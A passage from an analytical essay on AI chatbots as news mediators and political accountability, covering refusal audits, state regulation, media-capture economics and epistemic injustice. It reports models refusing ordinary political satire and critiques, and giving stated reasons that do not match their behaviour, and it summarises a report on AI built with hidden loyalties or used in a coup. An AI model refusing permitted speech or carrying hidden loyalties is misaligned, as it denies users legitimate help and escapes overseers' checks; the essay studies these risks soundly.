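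The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive governments, and 14% of those about the permissive ones. For opinions, they refused 41% of the time in both groups, and for violent material more than 90% in both. The average for criticism hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive governments | Refusals, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
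| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

Some of these figures conflict with another table in the Board's report, apparently because that table's row labels are in the wrong order. Google's two models behaved quite differently, so foreign speech laws do not force a company to build a model that refuses.

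Concern for users might explain many of the refusals. People can be imprisoned for writing a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, and several models mentioned such dangers. When models said there was no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, they cited risk in 133 of 232 explanations, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive governments. The models were also less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, so they do not seem to have refused out of sympathy.

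But safety does not fully explain the refusals. Taiwan does not punish people for criticising its leaders, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined all five requests for a flyer about Xi but then produced all five about Donald Trump, even though it said in one refusal that it could not critique "any other political leader" for use in a protest. As the Oversight Board warned, a model's stated reasons are not a reliable account of why it refused. A flyer with a warning about the legal risk would also serve users better than a refusal, since it would alert people in places like Riyadh and still help those who face no such risk.

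The companies have not offered their own explanation. The Associated Press emailed several of them about the Board's findings and received no immediate reply, Tang reported. The Board cannot make them answer because it has no formal way to influence the companies it tested, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Suzor, a member of the Board, suggested in *An Export We Don’t Want* that poor checking by the companies could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

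Refusal rates also change quickly. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* notes that vague company rules often led to undue restrictions in February 2024, but that some models had become more open by April 2025. The Board's percentages describe particular models in March 2026 and may not apply to later ones.

### Through rules and purchasing

China regulates AI answers directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A 2024 Chinese technical standard sets out a test for this, in which a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, some of which concern China's political system. A provider therefore cannot pass by refusing every political question, which may help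 explain why DeepSeek-R1 rarely refused outright and more often gave off-topic answers.

The effects reach beyond China. The Oversight Board ran DeepSeek's models on Google's cloud service, mainly in the United States, with the optional content filters switched off. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about the Chinese authorities were still favourable. The slant is in the model itself, and the rules and the training text may both have contributed to it. Because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, other companies can build that slant into their own products without noticing.

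In July 2025, after Grok produced insults against Turkish President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, a court in Ankara ordered some of the chatbot's posts blocked, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Such an order removes particular answers, and critics can see it and object. It would have a wider effect if developers responded by training their models to avoid the subject. The Board's results on whether models avoid it are mixed. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five of the flyers it requested against Erdoğan, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five.

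The US federal government has presented two measures as protection against hidden bias. One is President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour.

There is a reasonable case for the order. An agency that uses a model to summarise evidence needs to know whether someone has built a preference into it, and Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazis showed that a well-meant instruction can distort history. The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing their system prompts or similar documents to the agency, though not to the public. The case against it is that the government decides which answers are ideological, even though many of those answers are about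 the government itself. The conditions cover only what agencies buy, but a company that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all its customers to keep a federal contract.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, proposed a policy that would apply directly to consumer products. It acted under another order from Trump, dated 11 December 2025, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC (2026) argued that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort a system's answers for undisclosed ideological aims. A company could avoid liability by truthfully disclosing its model's aims, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what users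 expect.

This reasoning resembles the hidden-influence account of manipulation, which holds that manipulation is wrong because the influence is concealed. The FTC's theory would fit well if xAI's owner had secretly ordered Grok to ignore critical sources while the company advertised Grok as neutral. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, supports treating the integrity of AI answers as a consumer protection issue because Americans increasingly get information through AI systems.

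The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that developers have no unaltered model to return to, since every stage of building one involves subjective choices. It argued that the US Constitution protects those choices as speech, that the policy would restrict speech based on viewpoint, and that the disclaimers would force companies to speak. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, consumer lawyers at NCLC dispute the FTC's premise that reducing bias in a system makes it less accurate. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers might break the law as the FTC reads it. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, added that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, whereas the Oversight Board measured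 what models do.

EFF's point about the missing baseline is strong, and the research on state media supports it. A model that has learned from Chinese government scripts is slanted before its developer adjusts anything, and a developer who corrects the slant is deliberately changing the model's political answers. The FTC would presumably call that correction accurate, but then a government commission is deciding which corrections are accurate and which are ideological.

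The risk is smaller if the FTC polices only what companies promise, which is how Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* describes the proposal. A company could then protect itself by describing its model honestly. The statement was still a proposal in mid-September 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early November. Even a final statement would not be binding law, but companies would learn from it what the FTC intends to pursue and might change their models before any court considered the matter.

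### What a citizen could still find out

Suppose the state owns the town's water utility and officials have known about the solvent for months. Residents are least likely to find out if an AI system omits this without notice, because they have no reason to suspect an omission. In the DeepSeek audit, the model did not refuse any of the 15 topics on the environment and rural life, or drop all the keywords from any of them. But its answers departed from its reasoning more than they did on the comparison topics, which Qiu and colleagues took as a sign that it had diluted or deflected the subject. Such an answer could mention the wells but leave out who failed to close them.

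Residents who get a refusal at least know that they must look elsewhere. The Oversight Board asked the models for flyers, limericks, opinions and texts about violence, not for facts about wrongdoing, so its results mainly concern the later stage, when people who already know of a problem try to organise.

Text written by the state in training data mostly changes the tone of a model's answers. Waight and colleagues measured how favourable answers were, not which facts they contained, and a flattering account of the utility can still include the solvent readings. But a state that scripts the news can usually also delete reports it dislikes. If censors remove every account of the leak from the web, a model cannot learn about it in training or find it by searching when someone asks.

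China's rules govern what a provider may let its system tell the public, including facts. Turkey's order concerned insults, which are seldom evidence of wrongdoing, but a broad law against insulting officials can also cover true accusations. Neither US measure requires companies to leave out facts about officials, but companies may soften or drop such facts to protect a contract or avoid an investigation. To detect this, researchers would need to compare answers to the same questions from before and after the measures and count the facts that had disappeared.

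## Why one mediator differs from many

The argument that a central mediator weakens accountability depends on three claims: that people hold those in power to account less effectively when they know less about them, that silencing one mediator costs less than silencing many, and that AI is reducing the number of independent mediators people use. Researchers have tested the first claim well, but on newspapers rather than AI. The second rests mostly on economic theory, and the third is the least certain.

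### What happens when newspapers cover a politician less

It is hard to learn much by comparing politicians who get a lot of press with those who get little, because voters who care about politics read more news and know more anyway. *Press Coverage and Political Accountability* (Snyder and Strömberg, 2008) avoids this problem by using the accidental fit between newspaper markets and congressional districts. American newspapers sell around the towns where their advertisers are, while district borders follow population counts and party bargaining. Some districts match a newspaper's market, and others cut across several.

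In Missouri, 93% of the St. Joseph News-Press's readers lived in the state's northwestern district, so the paper had good reason to write about that district's representative. People in the southern part of the district read The Kansas City Star, which had only 18% of its readers in the district. Snyder and Strömberg scored each district from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of each paper's readers who live there. Papers that sell more copies in the district count for more in the average. A score of 1 means residents read only papers that sell nowhere else, and a score near 0 means they read papers whose readers mostly live elsewhere.

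Moving from 0 to 1 gave a representative about 50 more articles a year in a typical paper, which normally ran about 100. The share of residents who could name a candidate for the House of Representatives was about 30 percentage points higher, compared with an overall share of 31%. Representatives appeared 46% more often as witnesses before congressional committees, which is one way to ask for money for local projects. The gap between the voting records of Republicans and Democrats was about a quarter smaller, and federal spending per resident was about 10% higher.

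These figures compare the two ends of the scale, and most districts are much closer together. The standard deviation was 0.24, so a typical difference between districts produces about a quarter of each effect.

The evidence linking coverage to knowledge is the most convincing. When officials redrew the districts in 1992, the score rose in 1,376 counties and fell in 1,532, and residents' knowledge of their representative rose and fell with it. Residents of high-scoring areas were no better at naming their senators or saying which party controlled Congress, so they were not simply more interested in politics. The evidence for an effect on spending is weaker. In the comparison based on redrawn districts, the effect shrank to between 3% and 5% and was barely distinguishable from chance, perhaps because much of each year's spending was settled years earlier. Extra money for one district does not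 necessarily mean better government, but it suggests that representatives worked harder for people who could read about them.

*Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers, 2025) applied the same method to 98 state legislative chambers between 2000 and 2022. Only 10% of people surveyed could name their state legislator. That share rose by 2.9 percentage points when the match between newspapers and districts increased by one standard deviation. Legislators in these better-matched districts missed 8% fewer votes and sponsored about two more bills, and voters rewarded moderate candidates more. The effects are modest, but all point towards more effort and closer attention to the district.

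In Myers's data, however, better coverage also increased the advantage of sitting legislators by about a percentage point, from a base of four. Snyder and Strömberg found the same tendency in Congress, where half the respondents in contested races had read about the incumbent and only 15% about the challenger. Voters may be re-electing politicians who have earned it, or incumbents may simply be better known. Myers concluded that the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

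### What carries over from newspapers to AI

An AI mediator that leaves out a politician's record should have an effect in the same direction as a newspaper that never covers it. The size of the effect is unknown, because these studies measured how much newspapers wrote about ordinary politics, not the effect of hiding a single damaging fact. Snyder and Strömberg also found that people were no better at naming a candidate where television markets fitted districts more closely, so other popular news sources may not work like newspapers.

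Newspapers also show people news they weren't looking for. Someone who buys a paper for the football results sees the headline about the council on the way to the sports pages. A chatbot mostly answers what people ask, and few people ask about their state legislator. Even an honest AI mediator could therefore leave the public knowing less, if people use it instead of a newspaper and never think to ask about their government.

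For people who do ask, AI could fill the gap in local coverage that these studies relied on. A resident whose local paper covers a different district could ask how her own representative voted last month, and the AI could answer from the official record. But an AI system can only pass on what somebody has recorded. By one count that Myers cites, the number of full-time newspaper reporters covering state legislatures fell by 34% after 2014, and no mediator can retrieve stories that went unwritten because those jobs were lost.

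### The price of silence

*Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (Besley and Prat, 2006) models how a politician could keep bad news from voters in a country without censorship. Besley and Prat use "capture" to mean that the news media stay silent in return for a benefit from those they should report on.

In the model, a politician holds office and is either good or bad. If she is bad, the country's news outlets may obtain proof of it, and if one does, they all do. Outlets cannot invent stories, so a bad politician's only option is to pay them to withhold the proof. She makes each outlet a private offer, and only those that refuse publish the proof. Voters then keep her or replace her with a challenger they know nothing about.

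The outcome depends on four quantities. The number of outlets is n. The value to the politician of staying in office, her rent, is r. The audience revenue from the story is a, which is split equally among the outlets that publish it, so a lone publisher gets all of it. The transaction cost, τ (tau), is the amount the politician must spend to give an outlet one unit of benefit. It is low for a cash bribe where nobody enforces the law, and strict rules and the risk of prosecution raise it.

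Suppose r = 12, a = 2 and τ = 1, and there are five newspapers. If all five published, each would earn 2/5, or 0.4. Paying each paper that amount, 2 in total, would not keep them all quiet. An editor who expected the other four papers to stay silent would turn down the 0.4 and publish, because hers would be the only paper with the story and would earn the whole 2. The politician therefore has to pay each paper 2, or 10 altogether.

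The incumbent cannot save money by paying only four of five outlets, because the fifth would tell everyone. She therefore buys all n outlets or none, at a total price of nτa. She pays when that is less than r, the value of the office to her, which means when n is below r/(τa), or 6 in this example. One outlet would cost her 2 and five would cost 10, so in both cases she captures the press and stays in office. Six would cost 12, exactly what the office is worth. Seven would cost 14, so she pays nothing and the papers publish.

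Having many papers protects against silencing only because each paper is tempted to be the only one with the story. If each had settled for an equal share, which is 0.4 with five papers, the total would have been 2 however many papers there were, and a hundred newspapers would have been as easy to silence as one.

Suppose that, in the model, half of all politicians are bad and the outlets find proof in 80% of those cases. Voters with a free press remove 40% of incumbents, all of them bad, while voters with a captured press remove none because they never see the proof.

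Who owns the outlets matters as well as how many there are. If τ doubled to 2, silencing one outlet would cost 4, and the politician could no longer afford to silence more than three. Besley and Prat expected τ to be low for state-owned media and for outlets whose owners have other businesses, since a politician can reward those businesses without paying the outlet. Until 2003 the Fiat group controlled two of Italy's three leading national newspapers, and it stood to gain from limits on car imports from Asia. An AI company that sells computing services to the government, or needs its permission for a merger, could be rewarded in the same way. Barriers to entry also make capture easier because they keep the number of outlets low, and few companies can afford to build a leading AI model.

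The model fits real cases loosely. Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers held more than three-quarters of the market, the head of government had been in office for 10.8 years on average, compared with 5.3 elsewhere, and corruption was higher. This is only a correlation, since a government that wants to stay in power may also be why few newspapers survive. Evidence from Peru is more direct. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under President Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of his bribes, and he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

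### When readers reach the papers through one mediator

Suppose the town with the contaminated wells has seven newspapers, and the mayor wants to keep the inspector's readings quiet. Silencing each newspaper would cost her 2, so silencing all seven would cost 14. Her office is worth only 12 to her, so all seven publish. But the residents no longer read the newspapers themselves. They ask one AI mediator, which reads the papers for them.

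The mayor no longer needs to pay off the papers. If the mediator would earn 2 from including the story, she can pay it 2 to leave the story out, and the seven articles stay online where hardly anyone sees them. The model's assumption that one outlet's report informs all voters fails here. Besley and Prat assumed this because readers move to whichever outlet has the news. When a central mediator leaves the story out, readers do not learn that any outlet has it.

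Someone who wants to suppress a story can pay either all the papers or all the mediators to keep quiet, whichever is cheaper. Three mediators at 2 each would cost the mayor 6, which she could easily afford. It would take seven mediators to make the town as safe as it was when people read the papers themselves. The papers also lose their reason to investigate, because a story nobody sees brings in no revenue.

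Silencing a mediator may cost even less than 2. A newspaper with a scoop sells more copies that morning, but a chatbot's answers are private, and few people will change assistants because one mentioned the wells and the other did not. If including the story is worth only 0.5 to each mediator, silencing three costs 1.5. Several mediators protect the public only if people compare their answers or hear from someone who has.

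However, Besley and Prat left out what an outlet loses if its readers discover its deal with the government. A worldwide AI company would be foolish to risk its customers' trust as a favour to one mayor, who has little to offer in return. A national government can offer much more, and can also threaten the company. So the model gives more reason to worry about national politics than about a town council, although the town's residents have fewer other ways to find out what their council is doing.

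The model concerns deliberate silence, but the number of mediators also matters for accidental omissions. Seven editors are unlikely to all lose the same story on the same morning, but a faulty spam filter in a central mediator removes it for everyone.

### When more outlets make silence cheaper

Later economists have disputed the conclusion that more outlets are always safer. In *The Price of Silence*, Trombetta and Rossignoli (2020) started from Besley and Prat's model and likewise dropped the assumption that one report informs everybody. In their version, some voters look for political news and will find it if any outlet carries it. The others read a single outlet for sport or gardening, and learn of a scandal only if that outlet reports it.

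A politician then needs to keep only half the voters uninformed, so once there are enough outlets she can let one of them publish. This also makes the other outlets cheaper to bribe, because an editor who refuses her money has to share the interested audience with the paper that already has the story.

Trombetta and Rossignoli worked through a case in which 40% of voters look for political news, an outlet's profit rises with the square of its audience, and the office is worth 1 to the politician. Their formula gives these costs:

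| Outlets | Outlets she must silence | Price of each | Total cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | Captured |
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | Captured |
| 3 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.96 | Captured |
| 4 | 4 | 0.28 | 1.12 | Free |
| 5 | 5 | 0.26 | 1.28 | Free |
| 6 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.40 | Captured |

With up to five outlets, each additional outlet raises the total cost of capture, as in Besley and Prat's model. With five, a single independent outlet would inform 52% of voters, enough to remove the incumbent. With six, it would inform exactly half, and the model assumes that the incumbent wins ties. She can therefore let one outlet publish, and the price of capturing the others falls sharply. Capture remains affordable with any larger number of outlets, and its total cost approaches zero as the number grows.

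The result needs two conditions. Fewer than half the voters must be looking for political news, which is probably true in most places. Profit must also rise faster than audience, meaning a paper with twice the readers earns more than twice as much. This can happen when advertisers pay for reach, but it will not hold everywhere. Trombetta and Rossignoli offered some support from real markets. According to research they cite, a new local newspaper in France cut the circulation of existing ones by nearly 20%. This matters because poorer papers are cheaper to buy. The share of hard news in the existing papers fell as well.

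This is a good objection to the idea that any increase in numbers helps, but a weaker defence of a central mediator, because in the example a single outlet is captured too. The safe range is four or five outlets that each make a decent income. Snyder and Strömberg made the related point that the fit between a newspaper's market and a district may matter more than competition between papers. Ten AI mediators would be of no use to the town if none of them ever checked the inspectorate's website.

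An AI mediator would have to be far more dominant to prevent a lawsuit than to decide an election. If just over half of a country's voters relied on one mediator and heard about politics nowhere else, it could decide an election by withholding information, even if the rest were well informed. But a lawsuit over the wells needs only one resident who knows about the solvent and is willing to sue.

### Whether AI leaves people with fewer mediators

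Concentration among mediators is different from concentration among sources. Everybody could use one assistant that quotes a thousand newspapers, or they could use twenty competing assistants that all quote the same ten.

The best evidence so far concerns sources. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) followed 8,082 news and media websites from January 2022 to December 2025, using estimates of how many visitors each site received from ordinary search results and from five AI systems: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and Perplexity. For 2025, it calculated a standard measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every site's share of visits, multiplied by 10,000. If one site received all the visits, the index would be 10,000.

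Ordinary search scored 57 on the index. The AI systems scored between 166 for Grok and 475 for Perplexity, three to eight times as much. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally visited sites that would produce the same concentration. That number is about 175 for visits from ordinary search, 60 for those from Grok and 21 for those from Perplexity.

Yet AI systems sent people to more reliable sites than search did. Zhou and colleagues used publishers' accuracy ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, weighted by visits to each site, and found that the AI systems did 13–33% better than search. The sites' political slant was similar to that of sites reached through search, except that Claude's leaned further left. Academic journals received 10–16% of visits from AI systems and 1.7% from search. Newspapers received 6–13% of visits from AI systems and almost 24% from search.

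This is probably an improvement for a reader with a medical question, but less clearly so for a resident who wants to know what the council did last night, since journals don't cover that. Part of the reason is that newspapers have blocked AI systems. By December 2025, 3,224 of the sites, mostly newspapers and reliable publishers, had at some point disallowed at least one system's crawler, the program that fetches pages. When a site blocked Perplexity, its visits from Perplexity fell by almost half, and most of the lost visitors went to other large sites that were still open to Perplexity. The concentration of Perplexity's referrals more than doubled between its launch and the end of 2025.

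These figures measure only clicks, not what the answers contained. Many people read an answer without clicking on anything, so the system may have used a small local paper's story without sending the paper any visitors.

They also do not measure how many mediators people use. The companies' October 2026 web traffic shares, given earlier, correspond to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,800. This is highly concentrated, roughly what two or three companies of equal size would produce. Whether it is more concentrated than before depends on the comparison. Google already handled most web searches when chatbots appeared, so someone who now uses both Google and ChatGPT has gained a mediator, while someone who used to read two newspapers and now asks only ChatGPT has lost one. Testing the argument requires knowing how many independent systems each person consults, which market shares cannot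 show.

A mediator can also become more powerful while the number of mediators stays the same. Google's traditional results page listed sources, so a resident who distrusted the utility's reassuring page could open the inspectorate's page just below it. When the results page includes an AI summary, Google's system has already selected between those sources for her.

Different mediators may not be independent, because they learn from much of the same text. The research on state media described above found similar leanings in models from two rival American companies, which did not need to coordinate for this to happen. If several mediators also rely on the same few publishers, anyone who can silence those publishers does not need to approach the mediators. Zhou and colleagues' results are reassuring in one respect, since the five systems differed a good deal in concentration, accuracy and slant.

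AI may be reducing the number of independent mediators for some people, but it is not doing so for others. The evidence does support the claim that AI systems send their users to a narrower range of sources than search does.

### When the owner is the one who must answer

In Besley and Prat's model the politician and the outlet are separate, so she has to pay it to suppress a story. A company that owns a mediator and wants to hide its own conduct has nobody to pay. It gives up the audience the story would have brought, worth 2 in the example, and avoids the transaction cost τ. This saving is large where the law is strict. If τ were 5, an outsider would have to spend 10 to buy the same silence. The company also leaves no payment for a prosecutor to find.

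Independent rivals are most valuable when one AI system has biased instructions. The line in Grok's system prompt that protected Elon Musk in February 2025 did not affect people using ChatGPT. If Grok had been the only mediator in wide use, the same line would have affected nearly everyone.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, considers a much more extreme case, in which a small group uses AI far more capable than today's to seize control of a country. Most of the report concerns soldiers and weapons, but two of its arguments also apply to information. The first is that leaders have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse the orders or reveal them. AI systems that obey one person would remove that check. An owner who today has to ask an engineer to bury a story could tell an AI system to do it. The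 second is that companies or officials could build AI systems with a hidden loyalty to one person, which testers would find hard to detect.

Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if one project is far ahead of the others. It advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks, and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

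One reply is that the defenders start with the law, the courts and most of the population on their side. They can also inspect a system before they depend on it, and use AI to look for tampering. Forethought itself argues that safeguards could make the danger very small if work on them starts early. Powerful people have a reason to support such safeguards, because none of them can be sure that someone else won't seize control.

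Most of these advantages depend on the defenders finding out in time. If the public, the press and the inspectors all get their information through the system they are supposed to be watching, their numbers help them much less. The reply is therefore strongest while several capable AI systems are controlled by people who do not answer to one another.

### One good mediator or several poor ones

The most serious argument for a central mediator is that it might be more accurate. Checking facts costs money, and a large company can spread that cost over hundreds of millions of users. Zhou and colleagues' results give this some support. Perplexity sent people to the narrowest range of sources and had the highest accuracy score. Grok sent them to the widest range and had the lowest score of the five AI systems, although it still beat search. Five systems are too few to establish a rule, but they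 show that a system with more varied sources can be less accurate. A single mediator also gives people a common set of facts to argue about.

Suppose one excellent mediator reports the town's water readings in 95% of cases, while each of five mediocre ones does so in 60%. A resident who asks only once is much better off with the excellent mediator, but the town as a whole may be better off with the five. If the five make their mistakes independently, the chance that all of them miss the readings is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If the town relies on the excellent mediator alone, there is a 5% chance that nobody sees the readings.

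That calculation favours the five mediators only if the residents who see the readings tell the others. If they don't, 40% of the town will go on drinking the water. The calculation also fails if the five share a weakness. For example, if they all use a search index that has dropped the inspectorate's website, they will all miss the readings, and the town will be no better off than with one mediator. Rules that increase competition help accountability only so far as they produce systems that fail for different reasons.

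The 95% figure also describes accidental errors, whereas someone who deliberately suppresses a story will choose the one that matters most to the people who should answer for it. An operator could suppress the story about the wells and keep an excellent record on everything else, which would give users good reason to trust it on the wells too. With a second mediator, even a mediocre one, at least some users would get a different answer and could ask why.

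## How a harm comes to be recognised as a harm

Even if competing mediators give a resident access to every fact, she may not see that anyone has wronged her. Suppose the whole town knows about the rashes and the solvent in the wells. If people regard rashes as part of living near a factory, as their parents did, nobody complains and the utility's director never has to explain anything. Residents will object only if they see the rashes as a wrong somebody did to them and as important enough to pursue. An AI mediator can influence how they see the rashes through the words it offers, the subjects it puts first and how it describes who did what.

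### A harm without a name

In 1974 Carmita Wood quit her job as an administrative assistant in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University. A distinguished professor there kept touching her, for instance by brushing against her breasts while he reached for papers. The stress had given her chronic pain in one arm, and her request to transfer to another department had failed. When she applied for unemployment benefits, an official asked why she had left. She could not find words for what had happened and said her reasons were personal. The New York Department of Labor denied her claim and rejected her appeal.

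The next year Wood went for help to a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist discussion group. Every woman in the group had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the behaviour to advertise it. Someone suggested "sexual harassment" (Clanchy 2023, *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*).

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made this her main example of hermeneutical injustice, from the Greek for interpretation. A person suffers it when she cannot make sense of an important experience or explain it to others, in significant part because her group has had too small a role in producing the concepts that everyone uses. Women had little say in the legal and political decisions about what counted as a good reason to leave a job. This exclusion makes the harm an injustice and not just bad luck. The missing concept is a hermeneutical gap.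 More information about the professor would not have closed it, because Wood already knew what he had done.

Several philosophers doubt that Wood failed to understand her own experience, since she chose to take it to a feminist group. Clanchy therefore treats the case only as a failure to make the official understand. That reading suits accountability because the forum needs the concept too. Residents may share a word for their complaint and still fail to persuade an inspector who does not recognise it.

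Having a word for a harm is not always enough for people to recognise it. Falbo (2022) argues in *Hermeneutical Injustice* that distorting concepts can crowd out an accurate one that people already have. Everyone knew what rape was when a Stanford student athlete sexually assaulted an unconscious woman, yet his father wrote to the judge about his son's inner strength and years of competitive swimming. People who imagine rapists as strangers or monsters find it hard to apply the word to an admired student. Similarly, a town's residents could know the word "poisoning" and never apply it to the plant that sponsors their football team. Maitra (2018) argues in *New Words for Old Wrongs* that a label such as "sexual harassment" lets people see an experience as a new instance of a wrong they already condemn, but also distorts their understanding of it.

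### When an AI system controls access to knowledge

*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) extends Fricker's account to systems that generate text and images. One kind of injustice it describes occurs when a system misrepresents people because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret their lives. For example, the image generator Midjourney showed Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors smiling broadly in group selfies like modern Americans.

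Another kind, which they call hermeneutical access injustice, occurs when a system withholds or distorts knowledge depending on who is asking. In their example, researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. For a strike on alleged Kurdish militants, the model gave lower numbers on average in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. For Israeli strikes, it gave higher numbers in Arabic than in Hebrew.

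Someone who reads a death toll that is too low lacks an accurate number rather than a concept, so it is fair to ask why this case belongs in Fricker's category. Kay and colleagues answered that groups who receive different information grow apart and lose the shared understanding they need to grasp each other's experiences. This is plausible, but the airstrike study measured only the differences in reported death tolls. The definition of access injustice also requires discrimination by identity. If a central mediator hid the solvent readings from everyone in the town, nobody would suffer an access injustice, even though the utility would still avoid questions.

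The idea applies most strongly to language. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares how widely people use each of 7,613 languages with how much of it appears online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but little presence in the sources that developers use for training, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large one. Khanna and Li class 27% of languages as strong in daily life but nearly absent online. They set both thresholds at the median, so this group probably includes many languages with far fewer than the "millions" of speakers they mention. Even so, Javanese suggests that tens of millions of people may describe their troubles in words that rarely appear in a model's training data.

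### A harm that ranks low

People can have a name for a harm and still pay it little attention. Suppose a resident asks her AI assistant what is at stake in the council election, and it lists parking, taxes and schools first and the contaminated wells seventh. The answer contains no false statements and leaves nothing out, but she is now less likely to bring up the wells with a candidate.

Researchers call this influence agenda-setting. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in a 1972 article on the 1968 US presidential election. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with the emphasis in the news those voters received. The two matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.967. The study could not show whether the news coverage had shaped the voters' priorities or responded to them.

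A randomised experiment later settled part of that question. King, Schneer and White spent years persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to work with them, 33 of which took part in the main experiment, reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). In each trial, two to five outlets prepared articles on a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as water, jobs or immigration. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose one for publication and used the other as the comparison.

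Over 35 trials, about three extra articles produced an average of 13,166 additional Twitter posts on their policy area within a week. That is 62.7% of an ordinary day's posts, or 10.4% of an ordinary week's. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions.

So a few articles in small outlets can change what people discuss in public. If a central mediator hid such articles from people who would have read them, some of that discussion would presumably not happen. But King and colleagues added articles and did not hide any, and posting on Twitter about water policy falls short of asking an official to explain her actions.

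### A harm that nobody seems to have caused

"A software error removed the readings from the answers" and "the operator installed a filter without testing it on official websites" can both be true of the same event. Accountability requires the second description because it identifies who acted and what they decided. With only the first, residents have nobody to question.

Voitl and Roth (2026), in *Frame-Checking Generative AI’s Role in Transmitting News*, object to the words "glitch" and "hallucination", arguing that they make AI errors sound like minor, temporary bugs. Their article is advocacy and does not test how readers respond to the words.

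Tests of this kind exist for human journalism. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) compared American television news stories from 2013 to 2019 about killings by police with stories about other gun homicides that identified a suspect. It treated "a police officer killed a man" as the clear version and counted four kinds of less clear wording: "a man was killed by a police officer", "a man was killed", "a man died" and "officer-involved shooting". At least one of these appeared in 35.6% of the stories about police and 28.8% of the others.

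In one experiment, 2,402 people read differently worded versions of a story about a police killing. Readers of versions whose grammar obscured the officer's role held the officer less responsible and were less likely to demand penalties, especially when the story did not mention that the victim had a weapon. Everyone read about the same death, so the difference in how much accountability they wanted came from the grammar.

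Moreno-Medina and colleagues found that television coverage tended to be vaguer when the police department's statement was vague. This is a correlation from six departments, but it suggests a risk for AI mediators, which often have to describe an event from whatever official account they retrieve. If a utility's press release says that "elevated levels were detected", the AI's answer may repeat that wording.

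AI summaries can also add blame. In an example from *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025), a human-written summary reported a study's finding that burgers and sausages in South Africa contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. A model's summary of the same article called this a growing scandal.

### When nobody complains

*Power: A Radical View* (1974), by the political theorist Steven Lukes, distinguishes three forms of power. The most visible is winning an open dispute, as when the plating company defeats the residents in a council vote. A less visible form is keeping the subject off the agenda, so that the council never votes. Lukes added a third and deepest form, in which the powerful shape what people want and perceive, so that they have no grievance to raise.

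An answer that lists the wells seventh influences the agenda. If the answer lacks a concept residents need, or describes what happened without saying who did it, residents may not see a grievance at all, which is closer to Lukes's third dimension of power. Fricker's account puts more emphasis on how a gap in shared concepts can persist without anyone working to maintain it.

People who do not complain may be content, so an observer who claims to know their real interests better than they do needs evidence. Lukes found some in Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted controls in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, did not adopt them until 1962, even though the company had hardly fought the idea in public. Lukes thought it reasonable to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, and the comparison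 suggests that Gary's long silence did not mean its residents were content.

The same kind of test for AI would compare otherwise similar towns that rely on different mediators. Nobody seems to have done this, so the claim that an AI mediator could keep a population from forming grievances is still an inference from the mediator's separate effects on wording and attention.

### Experiments on what AI answers leave out

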